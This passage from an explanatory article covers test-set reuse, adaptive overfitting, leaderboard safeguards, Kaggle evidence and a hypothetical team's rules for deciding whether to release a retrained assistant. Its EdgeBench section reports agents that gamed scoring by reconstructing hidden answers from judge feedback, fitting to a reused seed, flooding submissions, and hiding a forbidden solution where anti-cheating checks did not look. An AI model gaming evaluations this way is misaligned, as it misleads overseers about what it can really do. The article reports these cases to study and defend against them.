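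These networks had at most 120,000 parameters, and the theory omits much that matters for language models. The ε² bound applies to a vote of all the classifiers, but users normally get only the latest model. By the same proof, the third classifier alone could get 30% of the original cases wrong when ε is 0.1. Each classifier also learns from scratch, whereas M3 started with everything M2 had learned. The theory optimistically assumes that annotators can find every kind of error and that the standard never changes. But it is pessimistic in keeping ε fixed, since a better base model or training method could lower it.

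The 20 rounds that Wallace and colleagues ran produced better models than ordinary data did. This is consistent with the theory, because the lower bound shows only that a loop can stall, not that it usually will.

### How scores leak information

A team can also make a test set less reliable without ever training on it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the usual guarantee for a test score assumes the model doesn't depend on the test data. Changing the model in response to a test score breaks that assumption.

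Suppose the invented team fixes k snapshots before it sees any scores, then tests them all on n independent items. With 95% probability, every score is within

√(ln(40k) / (2n))

of that snapshot's true performance. For 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 points with one snapshot and 7.3 points with a thousand. Testing many models at once therefore does fairly little harm. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive analysis, in which an experimenter sees the earlier models' scores before designing the next one.

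In the adaptive case, the guarantee must cover every model the team might have trained after seeing different scores. A score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so ten scores have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and the team might respond to each with a different eleventh model. Setting k to 10³⁰ widens the margin to 19 points. If the team learned only whether each snapshot passed or failed, there would be 1,024 combinations, and the margin would be 7.3 points.

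These margins are worst cases, but someone can easily produce a large error on purpose. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and then submit the majority answer to each question. The final score would be about 60%, or about 79% with 1,000 sets, but they would still score about 50% on new questions.

Whoever runs a test can delay overfitting to it by controlling what each query reveals. But *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), by Moritz Hardt, cites proofs that no efficient method can guarantee even roughly valid answers to more than about n² adaptive queries, where n is the number of test examples and each query can depend on earlier answers. The proofs rely on standard assumptions about which problems computers can't solve quickly.

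One such method is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. It compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, which the analyst could already calculate. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. It would be a poor fit for M3, because M3's results on trained and held-back failures differ so much that almost every query would use some of the budget.

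The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015) has a narrower aim because it was designed for competitions, where a leaderboard only needs to show each team's best entry accurately. The Ladder reports a new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 82%, entries that score 79% and 82.5% are both reported as 82%, so the team can't tell which scored higher.

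The Ladder's guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test items, so halving the error takes eight times as many items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves the same rate for a simplified version. Hardt's randomized version improves the rate to 1/n^0.4. If we ignore constants, these rates give errors of about 10 and 6 points for 1,000 items, which are far too large to confirm M3's gain of 1.5 points.

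### Evidence from Kaggle

In practice, reusing test sets has done much less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Each competition divides its test items into a public and a private part without telling entrants which are which. Entrants see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. If entrants had fitted their models to the public items, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

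Public and private scores agreed closely in all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and in that one the public and private test data differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues found that overfitting typically had an effect of less than one percentage point among the top tenth of entries, where it should be worst. These entries had surprisingly large gaps between the two scores more often than teams' first entries, so there may have been some adaptation. However, even a tiny gap is statistically significant in a very large test set.

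Two more exceptions appeared among the top entries, both with effectively small test sets. One had only 90 public items, and the other had about 4,000 items from just seven people. The hypothetical team's 85 held-out failures are few enough to carry the same risk.

The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls such findings deeply surprising. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is slightly less reassuring. In about 40% of the searches for good training settings it studied, the search chose a setting that looked better on validation data but did worse on new data.

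The Kaggle results support using a large hidden test to choose between models, but they don't make it safe to train on failed cases. Kaggle's entrants never saw the correct answers and learned little more than a score from each entry. When a team trains on failures, the model sees the test messages and acceptable replies. Edition B is no longer hidden from M3, and memorizing 85 of its messages was enough to add 8.9 points to M3's score on the edition's sound items in one round.

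### Agents that exploit feedback

AI agents can query a test hundreds of times in a day and analyse every response. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, gives agents at least 12 hours per task and lets them submit work repeatedly for scoring. During development, its makers found several agents that had raised their scores without doing the intended work:

| Task | What the agent did | Score | For comparison |
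|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the flow of fluid past a cylinder | Worked out the hidden answers from the errors the judge reported, using over 400 submissions | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best physics model observed |
| Play the dungeon game NetHack | Made its results more random and submitted 311 times | 1,501 at best | 484 on average |
| Control a simulated walking robot | Fitted the controller to the one random seed that the judge reused | 301.5 | About 12 on average over 100 local attempts |
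| Write a program synthesizer | Moved a forbidden solution into a folder that the anti-cheating checks skipped | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best intended solution observed |

The first case shows how much detailed feedback can reveal. If a judge reports the absolute error of each prediction, two guesses are enough to find a hidden number. Guessing 0 reveals the number's size, and guessing that size reveals its sign. The average error over all predictions would reveal much less.

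These cases come from development and deliberate stress tests, so they don't show how often agents behave this way. *EdgeBench* revised or removed the affected tasks, gave less detailed feedback, limited the number of submissions and required a wait between them. It also tested variable behaviour on several hidden seeds, extended the cheating checks to every folder an agent can change, and cut off internet access where the answers were public. It acknowledges that these measures don't stop every attack.

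*EdgeBench* also keeps the agent's work and the hidden tests in separate software containers. The system scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results, so the researchers can track progress closely without giving the agent more feedback. The invented team could similarly withhold some scores from the people who train the model.

### Why new items of the same kind are not enough

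Hidden items and limited feedback don't help with behaviour that nobody tests. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between a developer, who wants a high published score, and an evaluator, who wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set there are situations in which the resulting model is worse for society than it could have been. If the evaluator instead picks one task at random from a private pool, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks the pool might contain. The loss to society is then at most

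4B · TV(μ, π),

where μ gives the real importance of each task and π gives the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator might test. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart μ and π are, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' performance on any task. Secrecy therefore works best with a developer who knows more than the evaluator and thinks the evaluator knows just as much.

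However, the developer learns from each round. If it starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and has seen m of the |F| possible tasks, the bound on the loss becomes 4B · m / (m + |F|). With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed in each round, the bound is 0.44B after five rounds. From the fourteenth round, the bound is above B and provides no information, since the loss can never exceed B. Revealing fewer tasks slows the developer's learning but makes each score noisier, because the variance of an average over k tasks is roughly proportional to 1/k.

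Replacing old items with new ones of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because the developer can learn which kinds of task the evaluator uses. The evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that the test has missed. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for these in incident reports and in audits of which languages and skills the test covers. In their simulation, which used data from a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss grew steadily when the evaluator never corrected the test's coverage, but rose at first and then fell when it did. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly, which, as they point out, is how many benchmarks work.

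The researchers' results depend on what developers believe about future tests, which is hard to measure. Adding new tasks takes work, and they note that HELM, a large public suite of tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

The invented team could make this mistake even if the same people evaluate and develop the assistant. If edition B contains only typed messages, every parallel set that follows its specification will too. The team could spend a year improving the assistant's score while the assistant still ignores false claims in users' screenshots.

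### Rules for the next rounds

The hypothetical team can protect its tests by putting one person in charge of them. That person stores the held-out items, runs the snapshots and tells the people training the model only what they need to know.

The training team can score validation items as often as they like, but they should have a fixed number of queries on held-back items, perhaps five per round with scores rounded to whole points. The keeper should use a final set only once, to compare a single candidate with the current model. If the team tried four equally good candidates on a final set of 1,000 items, the highest score would be up to about 1.3 points too high on average, nearly as much as M3's whole gain.

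After the team has evaluated the model on the final test set, it can reuse that set for validation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets so that the old one can become a validation set after each round.

The team should write down its acceptance rule before retraining, including the size of the final set and the smallest gain worth having. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever test the new model happens to pass.

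When edition C replaces edition B, the keeper should run the current and previous snapshots on both editions for at least one round, and reuse some private anchor items in edition C. Part of edition C should cover new kinds of cases, such as claims in screenshots, and be scored separately.

The team should retire an item once it has leaked, its answer is out of date, or someone has used it in training. The team should stop using an edition of the benchmark to choose between models when the best snapshots all score near the maximum, or when gains on it no longer carry over to fresh items. The old edition can still serve as a regression test. The team should also replace some items at random, because retiring only those that models pass would leave the faulty ones behind.

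Finally, the team needs a log. For every run, it should record the snapshot, benchmark edition, judge, harness and score, as well as who saw the result and what they decided. The log must include rejected candidates, because without them nobody can later work out how much of the winner's lead came from making many attempts.

### The decision on M3

Suppose the team wrote the following rule before it trained M3. A new snapshot had to meet all four conditions to replace M2.

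| Condition | M3's result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| On 1,000 fresh items, the whole 95% interval for the gain is above zero | Gain of 1.5 points, interval −0.5 to 3.5 | No |
| On the held-back failures, the lead over a re-run of M2 is more than two standard errors | 26 passes against 20, standard error 4.5 | No |
| On 1,000 true claims, the 95% interval for the rise in wrong corrections stays below 1 point | Not yet measured | Unknown |
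| Repeated runs reveal no new failures that could seriously harm a user | Not yet checked | Unknown |

M3 has already failed two conditions, so the team does not release it. M2 stays in service, with a line in its system prompt about checking medicine doses. The team also drops its plan to train a release version on all 170 failures in the same way, because the trial run has not shown that the method works.

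There is a reasonable case for releasing M3 anyway. Its estimated gain is positive, and if the team had no prior expectation either way, the fresh items alone would suggest a 93% chance that M3 corrects more false claims of this kind than M2. But part of that gain could come from M3 objecting more readily, and M3 also failed 45 fresh items that M2 passed.

The case for release is even weaker when the team plans to retrain every month. If it released every snapshot with a positive estimate, it would accept about half of all changes that had no effect, or about six in a year of twelve such changes. If it applied only the first condition, the chance of accepting at least one of the twelve would be about 26%.

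The rule will also reject many real but small improvements. If M3's true gain is 1.5 points, a test of 1,000 items would detect it only about 31% of the time. The team could make the next final set much larger, or keep it at 1,000 items and accept that it will reliably detect only gains of about 3 points or more.

For its next snapshot, M4, the team can also train on the 85 held-back failures, since it has already run them many times. It should add a wider range of new cases, with matched true claims. The fresh set used to test M3 becomes validation data, because the team has to read the changed verdicts to find out what went wrong. Once M4's training data are fixed, writers who have seen none of these items can start writing a new final set.
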